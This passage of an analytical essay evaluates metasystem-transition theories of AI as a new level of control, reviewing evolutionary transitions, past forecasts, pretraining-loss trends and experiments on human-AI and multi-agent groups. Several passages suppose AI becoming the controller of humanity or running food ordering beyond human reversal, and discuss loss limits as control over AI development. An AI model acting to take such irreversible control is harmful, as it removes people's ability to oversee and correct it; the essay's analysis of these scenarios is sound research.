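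Acceleration is also weak evidence that a new level of control will emerge. Growth can't accelerate toward infinity forever, but it may level off or end in collapse instead. Population growth, for example, slowed although no new level of control had appeared.

The same problem affects the biological series. Its second gap was 40% as long as its first, and its third was 65% as long as its second. If the next gap had been 40% to 65% as long as the third, a fifth level would have appeared between about 270 and 140 million years ago. De Castro and McShea's series has no fifth level. They speculate that ecosystems and the whole Earth are becoming larger integrated units, but do not count these as a dated step.

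Projecting the series further ahead is even less help in deciding whether something will happen by 2040. If every gap were 40% as long as the one before, infinitely many levels would have appeared by about 130 million years ago. At 65%, that would not happen for almost another 500 million years.

Extending the series backwards also implies a gap of more than 2 billion years before the first bacteria. The process that led to life would then have begun more than 5.8 billion years ago, over a billion years before the Earth formed. De Castro and McShea mention this as an interesting speculation and infer that life would have come from outside the Earth. It seems at least as reasonable to infer that the curve doesn't extend that far back.

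Multicellular organisms evolved many times, so biologists can compare cases and run experiments to find out which conditions favour cooperation between cells. Popper doubted that anyone could find a law of evolution, since life on Earth is a single process and watching one caterpillar does not reveal that it will become a butterfly, but his objection is too strong for the parts of the process that have happened repeatedly. The biologists' findings could help to predict what a group of AI systems would do under given rules of copying and selection, but not when the next transition will happen.

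### Who chose the steps?

McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, compare lists of major transitions with the Great Chain of Being, an ancient ranking of creatures from the lowest up to people. They recall Mark Twain's mockery of the idea that the world's history happened for humanity's sake. They allow that such rankings may contain some truth, but then someone has to identify the property that increases, one that reptiles have more of than fish and less of than mammals. Without such a property, a forecaster has a sequence of events but no quantity to extrapolate.

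Turchin and Joslyn gave four examples of large transitions: molecules that copy themselves, multicellular organisms, intelligent organisms and human society. De Castro and McShea also list four steps, but only multicellular organisms appear on both lists. People who extrapolate the first list will probably expect a more intelligent society, while the second suggests colonies nested inside something larger.

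The philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell object that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list mixes events that seem to have happened once, such as the acquisition of mitochondria, with events that evolution has repeated many times. In *Problems with major transitions*, they argue that a theory of regularities has to be about repeated events. They also think a list that starts with increasing complexity and ends with human language invites people to read it as a story of progress.

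The evolutionary biologist Matthew Herron (2020) accepts that the list lacks unity and proposes keeping only the events that created a new level of selection. O'Malley and Powell reply that this criterion, applied consistently, would include every lasting merger of two organisms, which could be thousands or even millions of events. Most of them changed little outside their own lineage.

A short list of important events has too few cases to reveal a rule. A long list would show how often new individuals form, but a typical case would be one alga living inside another, and a forecaster could learn little from that about an AI system that runs an economy. The philosopher Adrian Currie argues that whether an event counts as major depends on what the investigator is trying to explain.

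The lists also leave out failures. Suppose 1,000 groups of cells begin to cooperate, but 990 soon fall apart and only ten become lasting organisms. Someone who studies only the survivors will conclude that cooperating cells become organisms, although 99% of the groups did not. To estimate the chance that a network of people and AI will become a new whole, we would also have to know about the networks, alliances and empires that broke up.

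The choice of milestones can even make steady change look like acceleration. Suppose people made one important invention every century for the last 6,400 years, and three historians each pick some of them as milestones.

| How the historian chooses | Milestones, in years ago | Gaps, in years |
|---|---|---|
| More from recent times | 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 | 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 |
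| Every tenth invention | 6,000, 5,000, 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 | 1,000 each time |
| More from ancient times | 6,400, 6,300, 6,100, 5,700, 4,900, 3,300, 100 | 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 |

The first historian finds that progress is accelerating towards a singularity, and the third finds that it has almost stopped, although the rate of invention never changed. The first historian's mistake is easy to make because people know more about recent events and divide them more finely. "Agriculture" may be a single milestone, while the telephone, the web and the smartphone are three. This habit also makes the singularity seem close whenever the historian lives, so someone who chose milestones the same way a thousand years ago would have expected it then.

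This objection applies less to De Castro and McShea, because they fixed one criterion, nesting, and looked for the first organism that met it. The objection is a serious problem for lists whose criterion changes as they move from cells to brains to computers.

### What the fossils show

McShea has done the most careful work on whether there is a trend at all. His 2001 paper, *The hierarchical structure of organisms*, built a finer scale by dividing the levels into sublevels. The level is the number of layers of nesting, and the sublevel is how far the largest unit has become an individual. For example, a bacterial colony with division of labour ranks above a single bacterium and below a complex cell. McShea then used fossils to plot the highest rank that any organism had reached at each time.

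McShea found that the maximum hierarchical level rose from the early history of life until some time after animals became common, roughly half a billion years ago. This held under both interpretations of the fossil record he tried. Under one of them, almost all the sublevels appeared in order. He also saw signs that the waiting times had become shorter, but he called both findings tentative until somebody had studied the biases of the fossil record.

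In *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution*, McShea and Changizi (2003) found the same acceleration, using nine data points by de Castro and McShea's count. McShea and Changizi added that the rise may have slowed or stopped afterwards, and that levels may sometimes have appeared out of order. The possible slowdown matters most for a forecast because it would cover the most recent half-billion years.

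The highest level that organisms reach can rise without any force pushing them upwards. Suppose 1,024 lineages start at level 1. In each round, half of the lineages at every level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay. After ten rounds, one lineage has reached level 11, while about two-thirds are at the three lowest levels.

Marcot and McShea (2015), in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, tested whether real lineages have a bias, with increases in integration more frequent than decreases. They studied smaller changes because there are too few major transitions for statistics. They collected published family trees of groups in which related species differ in how integrated they are. Among green algae, for instance, *Gonium* is a small plate of similar cells, while *Volvox* has separate cells for swimming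 and reproduction.

In most of their analyses, Marcot and McShea could not rule out equal rates of increase and decrease, and in several groups decreases were more frequent. They concluded that there is no strong general tendency for this kind of complexity to increase. A weak tendency could still exist, because small trees provide little evidence. If a tree contains six increases and two decreases, eight flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. But the groups with more decreases count against a general upward tendency.

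De Castro and McShea nevertheless reject the idea that the major transitions were random drift. In simulations, drift makes the maximum level rise ever more slowly rather than accelerate. Completed transitions also seem almost impossible to reverse, since parts such as mitochondria can no longer live alone. Both results could be true if lineages gain and lose integration about equally often until the parts become too dependent to leave, which locks in the level. The maximum would then rise without any general drive, and only the acceleration would need further explanation. De Castro and McShea also admit that they cannot rule out chance. For example, a rise in oxygen may have made complex cells possible, and something unrelated may have led to multicellular life.

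Even if life as a whole were driven toward higher levels, that would be little help in predicting the path of any one lineage. Bacteria have stayed at the lowest level for 3.8 billion years and still thrive.

McShea's data are also limited because he counts layers of nesting, while Turchin counts levels of control. McShea leaves out chains of command, because a captain commands a sergeant but does not contain one. Most of Turchin's ladder consists of the steps from simple reflexes to thinking. These steps added no level on McShea's scale, because a hydra, a dog and a person are all multicellular individuals. McShea's fossils therefore can't confirm that levels of control have increased.

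In *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) also doubts that human society belongs in the biological series. Like Joslyn, McShea points out that people belong to several groups at once, whereas each cell sits inside one body. People can also change jobs, and they have not lost parts as cells in a body have. McShea does not deny that society could become an individual in some other way. But if it did, the earlier transitions would be poor evidence about how it would happen, and still poorer evidence about a network that includes AI.

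### Testing the law of branching growth

Turchin's law of branching growth makes a claim about each transition separately, so it might hold even if the series as a whole can't be extrapolated. Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level* describes an "explosive increase" in the number of systems just below a new controller. In his 1977 book, Turchin made the stronger claim that these systems multiply *only after* the new level begins to form.

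That claim would be wrong if the systems multiplied before any controller existed, or if a controller worked well for a long time without the systems below it multiplying.

Cars look like a case of growth before control. The number of motor vehicles in the United States rose from about 8,000 in 1900 to more than 1.7 million in 1914, when Cleveland installed an early electric traffic signal. The signals came because there were already many cars. The roundworm *C. elegans* may be an example of control without growth, since its 302 nerve cells control a body of only about a thousand cells.

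A defender of the law could answer that police officers and the rules of the road already controlled the cars, and that multiplication is typical rather than certain. Each reply is reasonable, but if both are allowed, almost no evidence could count against the law. Turchin also wrote that a transition becomes apparent only after the lower level has multiplied, which makes the law even harder to test. If people recognise transitions by the growth that follows them, they will never find one without growth.

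Rapid growth in the number of AI agents may not be a good test of the law, because cheaper agents could also explain it. The law implies that the number of agents should grow rapidly once a program can divide work among them and check the results. But a company that spends $1,000 a day can run 100 agents at $10 each or 400 at $2.50, whether or not anything coordinates them. If both explanations make growth 95% likely, observing it doesn't change the odds between them.

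The law's prediction also depends on who is in control. If people control the agents, the agents should multiply. If AI became the controller of humanity, people would be the level just below it, so their number should grow greatly. People who fear replacement by AI expect the opposite, and such growth does not fit current projections that the world's population will peak this century. A defender could say that the systems below the controller are companies or ideas, not people, but would have to choose before seeing which of them had multiplied.

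### What a real forecast would need

A testable version of the law would have to specify a measured variable, a threshold, a time range and a rival hypothesis. Suppose 200 software companies want a program that coordinates AI agents. A lottery selects 100 to get it now, and the rest wait two years. All 200 can use the same models at the same prices. The variable is the number of agents each company runs. A defender of the law might predict that, after two years, the companies with the program will run at least three times as many agents as the others. The rival hypothesis is that cheaper agents explain the growth, in which case the two groups would run roughly equal numbers.

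If the first group ran only 10% more agents, this version of the law would fail. The defender couldn't claim that the waiting companies had a rudimentary controller, because everyone had agreed at the start on what counted as one. The defender added the factor of three, since Turchin gave no rate.

Success would support the law for software companies, but it would not show that AI is about to control society. That claim needs its own forecast, which might be that by 2035, AI systems will place more than half of a country's food orders and no person or institution will be able to reverse those orders within a week. A rival forecast would be that companies will automate the ordering but still be able to reverse it. Both forecasts include more automation, so only the ability to reverse the orders distinguishes them.

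Defenders of metasystem theory can reply that a framework may be useful without making forecasts. Turchin's standard allows for this, because he also counted as knowledge anything that generates further knowledge and, through it, eventually predictions. For example, the equation x + y = y + x is too abstract to check directly, but it implies that four apples and seven apples make the same total in either order. He admitted that the only test for informal ideas is to wait until they yield predictions. O'Malley and Powell likewise care more that theories of major transitions explain the large-scale structure of life than that they provide a unified list.

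Frameworks do sometimes work this way. We can't use natural selection to predict which species will exist in a million years, but Darwin used it to make a precise prediction in 1862. He had seen an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube almost 30 centimetres long, and he concluded that a moth with a tongue of about that length must exist. Biologists described the moth in 1903. McShea's scale has also been useful beyond its original purpose. Heim, Payne and colleagues (2017) used it in *Hierarchical Complexity And The Size Limits Of Life* and found that most of the increase in the size of organisms came with two jumps in complexity, not from gradual growth within levels.

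Metasystem theory has also guided practical work. Turchin used it in developing the supercompiler, a program that analyses other programs and rewrites them to run more efficiently, and it was part of the background to Bollen and Heylighen's learning web. These uses are good reasons to keep applying the idea in research, but they are not evidence that AI will become the next level of control, because a supercompiler would work just as well if no further transition took place.

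## What was forecast and what has happened

Enough time has passed to check most of the forecasts that Turchin, Russell and Heylighen made. A correct forecast supports a theory only if people needed the theory to make it. Anyone who followed the computer industry in 1989 could have predicted faster and better-connected computers, whatever they believed about evolution.

| Forecast | How specific | Outcome by late 2026 | Main basis |
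|---|---|---|---|
| A world society and government (Turchin and Joslyn, 1989) | No date or measure | Closer economic ties, no world government | The theory |
| People with linked nervous systems (Turchin and Joslyn, 1989) | No date, probably a small part of humanity | Experiments with two to four people at a time | The theory, plus existing brain research |
| A leap to higher consciousness (Russell, 1982) | Perhaps when 1% of people meditate, or at about ten billion people | Many more people meditate, no sign of a leap | Spiritual teaching and analogy |
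| Computer networks that link humanity (Russell, 1982) | Direction only | Happened | General knowledge of technology |
| A web that learns from its users (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) | A detailed mechanism, expected soon | Happened, mostly inside companies | Comparison with the brain |
| A global transition (Heylighen, 2007) | Around 2040, with little confidence in the date | Not yet due | Extrapolation |

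### World government

Principia Cybernetica dates the *Manifesto* to October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall fell, when it was reasonable to expect a world society. The world economy has since become more integrated. Trade has grown from less than 40% of world output to more than 55%, and about six billion people now use the internet.

Political integration has been much weaker. The United Nations had 159 members in 1989 and has 193 now, and half the increase came from the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Newer bodies such as the World Trade Organization limit what their members may do, but countries can leave international bodies, as the United States did when it left the World Health Organization in January 2026. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946.

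None of this refutes the *Manifesto*, because it set no deadline. Turchin and Joslyn had a theoretical reason to expect a controller above the nations, but H. G. Wells and others had called for a world state decades earlier, mainly to prevent war. Even a world government would therefore be only weak evidence for the theory.

### Linked nervous systems

The forecast of "human super-beings" with directly connected nervous systems is more distinctive. By 1989, neuroscientists had been recording and stimulating brains for decades, and the computer scientist Jacques Vidal had proposed connecting brains to computers in 1973, but few of these researchers expected groups of people to merge.

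Researchers have since sent simple signals from one brain to another without surgery. In 2014, Rajesh Rao and colleagues tested three pairs of people. One person in each pair watched a video game and imagined moving a hand to fire a cannon. A cap of electrodes detected the imagined movement, and a magnetic pulse to the other person's brain made that person's hand press the key to fire. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 83%. That year, Carles Grau and colleagues also sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from one person in India to three in France, coded as ones and zeros, at about two bits a minute.

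In 2019, Linxing Jiang and colleagues linked 15 people in five groups of three. Each group had to decide whether to rotate a falling block in a game like Tetris. Two members could see where the block would land, and each sent a yes or a no to the third, who made the decision without seeing this. The third member perceived each answer as a flash of light or no flash. The groups were right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

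These three experiments had 25 participants in all. Turchin considered the senses a very poor channel between brains, but the direct links built so far carry much less information. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speech conveys about 39 bits a second. That is more than a thousand times the rate of the direct link between India and France.

Implants give a much clearer signal than a cap of electrodes, but they connect one brain to a computer, not to another brain. Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 participants in trials of implanted brain–computer interfaces up to the end of 2023, and Neuralink reported 21 in its own trials in January 2026. Most of these people are paralysed and use the implant to move a cursor or speak. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease who could converse through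 his implant at about 32 words a minute.

Devices that send signals into the nervous system are much more common than devices that read signals from it. More than a million people have cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals in the auditory nerve. If we combined both kinds of device, one person could send words straight to another, but this would still be conversation. A super-being in Turchin's sense would also need a controller over the joined brains, and nobody has tested anything like that.

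### Higher consciousness

Meditation, Russell's main method for raising consciousness, has spread. In a large American health survey, the share of adults who had meditated in the past year rose from 7.5% in 2002 to 17.3% in 2022.

If 1% of people meditating were enough for an age of enlightenment, as the Maharishi claimed, the United States should have entered one long ago. A defender could reply that he meant only Transcendental Meditation. The supposed effect on crime is easier to check. The US violent crime rate fell by about a quarter between 2002 and 2022, but it had fallen by about a third in the previous ten years, so the spread of meditation did not speed up the decline. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted also fell, from 46% in 1972 to about a third in recent surveys.

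The world's population passed eight billion in November 2022, the lowest number at which Russell thought the leap might happen. His website says that his predictions about computer networks and changing social values "are now being realized", but it gives no figures for the change in values.

In 1982, when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, connected only a few hundred computers, Russell correctly expected such networks to change how humanity lives. But this forecast did not depend on his idea of a living planet. The American computer scientists J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor had predicted in 1968 that people would form online communities based on common interests, wherever they lived.

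### A web that learns from its users

The Brussels group made the most successful forecast. In 2007, Heylighen expected software to learn users' interests from their behaviour, including preferences they were barely aware of, so that users would not have to type keywords. This is a good description of TikTok, which chooses videos based mainly on what a person has watched. YouTube said in 2018 that its recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time.

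Search engines also learn from their users, more directly than PageRank did. Evidence in the American government's antitrust case against Google showed that the company uses 13 months of data on users' searches and clicks to help rank its results. In his 2024 ruling, Judge Amit Mehta noted that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much. A web that learns from its users therefore gives a large advantage to whichever company already has the most users. Each click strengthens some results and weakens others, much as Bollen and Heylighen proposed, but the strengths are a company's private property.

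It is less clear how much credit the theory deserves. The comparison with the brain gave Heylighen a mechanism, which is why his forecast is so much more specific than the others. But researchers at Xerox had built a system in 1992 that filtered documents by other readers' reactions, another team did the same for online news in 1994, and neither needed the idea of metasystem transitions. Heylighen's forecast did depend on Turchin's theory for the claim that the learning web would become a higher level of organisation, but better recommendations don't show that it has.

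Language models also learn from people by training on what people have written. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the methods and text collections publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer text collections reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer model designs by a factor of 3.7.

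This supports Heylighen's view that much of the network's intelligence comes from the traces people leave in it, though the result may not hold for far larger commercial models. But researchers made the better text collections by gathering more pages, extracting the text and filtering out what they considered poor, so the collections did not organise themselves.

### General ability in a few companies' models

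Heylighen expected the web to need formal categories before machines could reason about its contents. His examples included a request for all birds that do not fly and a search for leading researchers on globalisation who cite a certain author, have a PhD and work in a NATO country. In his account, programs would answer such questions by applying strict rules to a network of concepts whose definitions everyone had agreed on.

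By 2011, Heylighen had noted that this "semantic web" was much harder to build than its supporters had foreseen, because people can't agree on how to divide the world into categories. Language models made most of that agreement unnecessary. They answer the question about birds from ordinary text, and AI systems that can search the web can also draw up the list of researchers.

The same models can write programs, translate and prove theorems, though no one designed a separate mechanism for each ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the methods of AI development as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. Turchin, Russell and Heylighen did not foresee this, and hardly anyone else did.

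They also did not foresee that a few companies would own the result. Training a leading model costs so much that only these companies can afford it, and they decide what the model will and won't do. Heylighen had praised the web as more open and democratic than the centralised systems that Otlet and Wells imagined. Otlet and Wells came closer on this point, since hundreds of millions of people now put their questions to a handful of central systems. But they were wrong about how such a system would be built. They expected large numbers of workers to index knowledge, whereas the way a model stores knowledge develops during training.

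Ownership matters for the theory because Heylighen's global brain has no one in charge. That may still be true of the network as a whole, but a few of its members have far more influence than we would expect from his mechanisms.

### A forecast with numbers

AI researchers also make forecasts, some of them about quantities they measure regularly. The best example is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data.

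Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with a short sentence that ends in the word "chocolate". The model gets everything except that last word, and we check how high a probability it gave to "chocolate" coming next. We repeat this for every token in the text, take minus the natural logarithm of each probability, and work out the average. Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Then

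loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77

Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, and here it is about 2.2. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between roughly two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of one.

The loss is useful for planning because, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such forecasts rely on a regularity that Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, and his colleagues found in 2020. The loss falls by about 11% each time the computing power for training grows tenfold, provided the model and its data grow too. Over three tenfold increases, a loss of 1.00 would fall to 0.89, 0.79 and then 0.71. Each drop is smaller than the one before, so if computing power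 grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and has fallen by about 14% a year in the second.

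The scaling law had suggested a slowdown, and the old trend had suggested no change. People could see almost immediately that both were wrong. After half a year, the old and new rates give results that differ by 0.067, which equals three years of progress at the old rate. Even after 37 years, nobody can tell how far the *Manifesto*'s forecast of a world government is from the truth.

A forecast can fail for different reasons. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research all at once. If so, the speed-up would be a period of catching up, and it should end. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an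 artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its sample is small. The blogger doubts Ord's explanation but thinks it possible.

The size of the speed-up is also uncertain, because there are only 13 models and the estimate depends heavily on how one draws the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times. It also reports that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This is some evidence against a cause specific to OpenAI, but the two companies used different data, so we can't compare their curves directly.

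### What the loss leaves out

We cannot tell from a lower loss what a model will be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns the model a good score on practice tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

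Techkoll reports a case of the reverse, in which two such indexes did not change pace to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively explains this by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem. Improving that skill raises scores on the indexes but can leave the loss almost unchanged.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, tests which curve best describes AI progress, including the hyperbolic type that Heylighen used for his date of about 2040. It fits each curve to part of the record and checks how well the curve predicts the rest. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. The best description of all three was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason in writing before they answer and a flatter one for models that do not. The acceleration therefore seems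 to have come from the invention of reasoning models, and it does not point to a date at which progress becomes infinite.

Numerical forecasts can also be far off. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, projected the length of tasks that AI systems would be able to complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared this projection with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected length was 111 times what OpenAI observed and 114 times what Google observed.

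Part of this gap is probably because the projection started from tidy test tasks, while the companies recorded ordinary research work, which is messier. Even so, Naam could say how large the gap was and whether it was growing, and the forecasters can answer by showing which tasks they meant.

Pachocki published OpenAI's record because he wants AI companies to use the loss for more than forecasting. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. This would be a form of control over AI development in Turchin's sense, with the loss as the representation and the limit as the restriction on what companies may do next. But a limit on the loss alone would not have stopped the step from GPT-4o to o3, because the loss hardly changed.

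## Do people and AI agents act as one system? The experimental evidence

Pretraining loss measures one model at a time, but metasystem theories are about what happens when many systems join. If people and AI systems are becoming one larger system, experiments on groups should already show signs of it.

The theories imply different signs that a group acts as one system. Turchin's implies that something in the group represents its members and limits what they do. Heylighen expects members to coordinate through shared traces, conformist pressure to restrain free riders, and the group to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Russell expected members to support each other spontaneously, without having to be restrained. Biologists would look for ways the group suppresses conflict, such as honeybee workers eating each other's eggs. A sceptic who sees these groups as only collections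 of individuals would expect the best member to do about as well alone as the group does, and cheating to spread whenever it benefits the cheater.

### Groups of people

In 2010, the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups differ in general ability, as individuals do. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation. The members' average intelligence correlated with this factor at only 0.15. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and when nobody dominated the conversation.

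In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people and found almost the opposite. The members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. But in 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and found one. How the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

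Even if the factor is real, it means only that some groups are consistently better than others. A group can score well on it without outperforming its best member. The researchers also set all the tasks, and the groups broke up after a few hours, so the groups had little chance to develop their own goals.

### People working with AI

When one partner is an AI system, researchers can compare the pair with each partner alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person does better with AI than without it, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either partner alone.

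In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found augmentation, meaning that people with AI did better than people alone. On average they found no synergy, which would require the pair to do better than either could alone. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. A person who overrules the AI can correct its mistakes but also spoil its right answers. For example, out of 100 reviews, someone who corrects eight wrong answers and spoils twelve right ones would lower the score from 73 to 69.

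The result was the reverse with pictures of birds, where people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), pairs generally beat both partners when the person was better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, human involvement will lower the score on more and more tasks as AI improves.

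*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same team, includes many more experiments with generative AI. In 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI outperformed about 70% of those without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 analysis.

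Some of this shortfall may come from the design of the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 publications behind the 2024 figures. In most of the experiments, people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Synergy was somewhat higher when researchers told participants how their decisions had turned out, though the evidence is tentative.

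*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with AI scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher than people working alone. They gained even on questions the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. In a second dataset, where people received the AI's advice but could not reply to it, they gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong.

The study also suggests that people adapt to the AI, while current models do not yet adapt to the person. Heylighen and Joslyn held that the controller is the side whose actions affect the other more. By that measure, the AI could be the controller, even though the person started the conversation and can end it at any time. But the person still chooses the conversation's purpose, so the AI mainly influences how people work.

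### Measuring what only the group knows

A group might also have information that its members lack. Suppose two agents, A and B, each hold a card marked 0 or 1, and we want to predict a result that depends on the cards.

| How the result depends on the cards | Information from A's card | Information from B's card | Information from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cards always match, and the result is the number on them | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
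| The result is the number on A's card | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to A |
| The result is 1 if the cards differ and 0 if they match | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

In the last row, neither card alone helps predict the result, but the two together determine it. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome.

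Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had already tested groups of AI agents for such information. One of the tests asks whether the group's present result predicts its next result better than the members' separate actions do:

S = I(group now; group next) − the sum of I(member now; group next)

I is the amount of information, in bits, that one thing gives about another. If the result in the last row of the table carried over to the next round, S would be 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. For the first row, it would be 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. A positive S means that the whole gives more information about its own future than the total of what each part gives separately.

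The agents played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 64. If all ten agents say 6, the total is 60, and if they all switch to 7, it is 70. If they always change their numbers together, the total will alternate between 60 and 70 and never reach 64. They can succeed if four of them say 7 while the other six say 6.

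Riedl ran 600 groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also had a persona with an occupation and personality. In the rest, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Personas made the agents differ from one another in stable ways, and adding the instruction also made their guesses fit together better.

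Riedl found synergistic information in all three conditions. However, only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual test of statistical significance on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence comes from combining all the groups, so we can't use it to determine whether any particular group is more than a collection of agents.

The groups with only the rules also carried synergistic information, although their members were hardly coordinated. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergistic nor redundant information predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this combination as different roles and a common goal. He warns that such synergy does not imply consciousness, so it can't support Russell's idea of a shared mind.

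### Pooling facts and sharing work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents that could talk to one another chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others did not, and these private facts favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model were right in about 85% of cases, but groups of the other models were right in only 17% to 36%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of people make the same mistake, because discussion tends to return to what everybody already knows.

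These groups had all the information they needed but failed to use it. A network can therefore contain more knowledge than any of its members and still make worse decisions than one well-informed member would.

Groups did better when the work was easy to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. Without being assigned roles, the agents built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. About half of the 266 were in parts of the software that the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the same parts, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the main benefit of coordination was that the group searched different places.

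Building something together was harder. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a fantasy browser game. Agents running older models often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Most of the newer models avoided conflict by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and combined most of the work. Making one agent the chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

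### When every agent has the same idea

Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Models from different companies also give similar answers. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver."

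People who use these models may therefore produce more similar work. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them see story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better and more creative, especially when the writers were less creative, so each writer had a reason to use the AI. But these stories resembled one another more than the stories people wrote without help.

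A group gets weaker when it loses variety, because its members can no longer correct one another. In Ashby's terms, any number of copies that always respond the same way have no more variety than a single copy. Suppose five advisers are each right 80% of the time, and the group follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the group is right about 94% of the time. If all five are copies that make the same mistakes, the group is right only 80% of the time, and nobody objects when it is wrong. Riedl and Rosas make the same point in terms of information, since identical parts can supply only redundant information.

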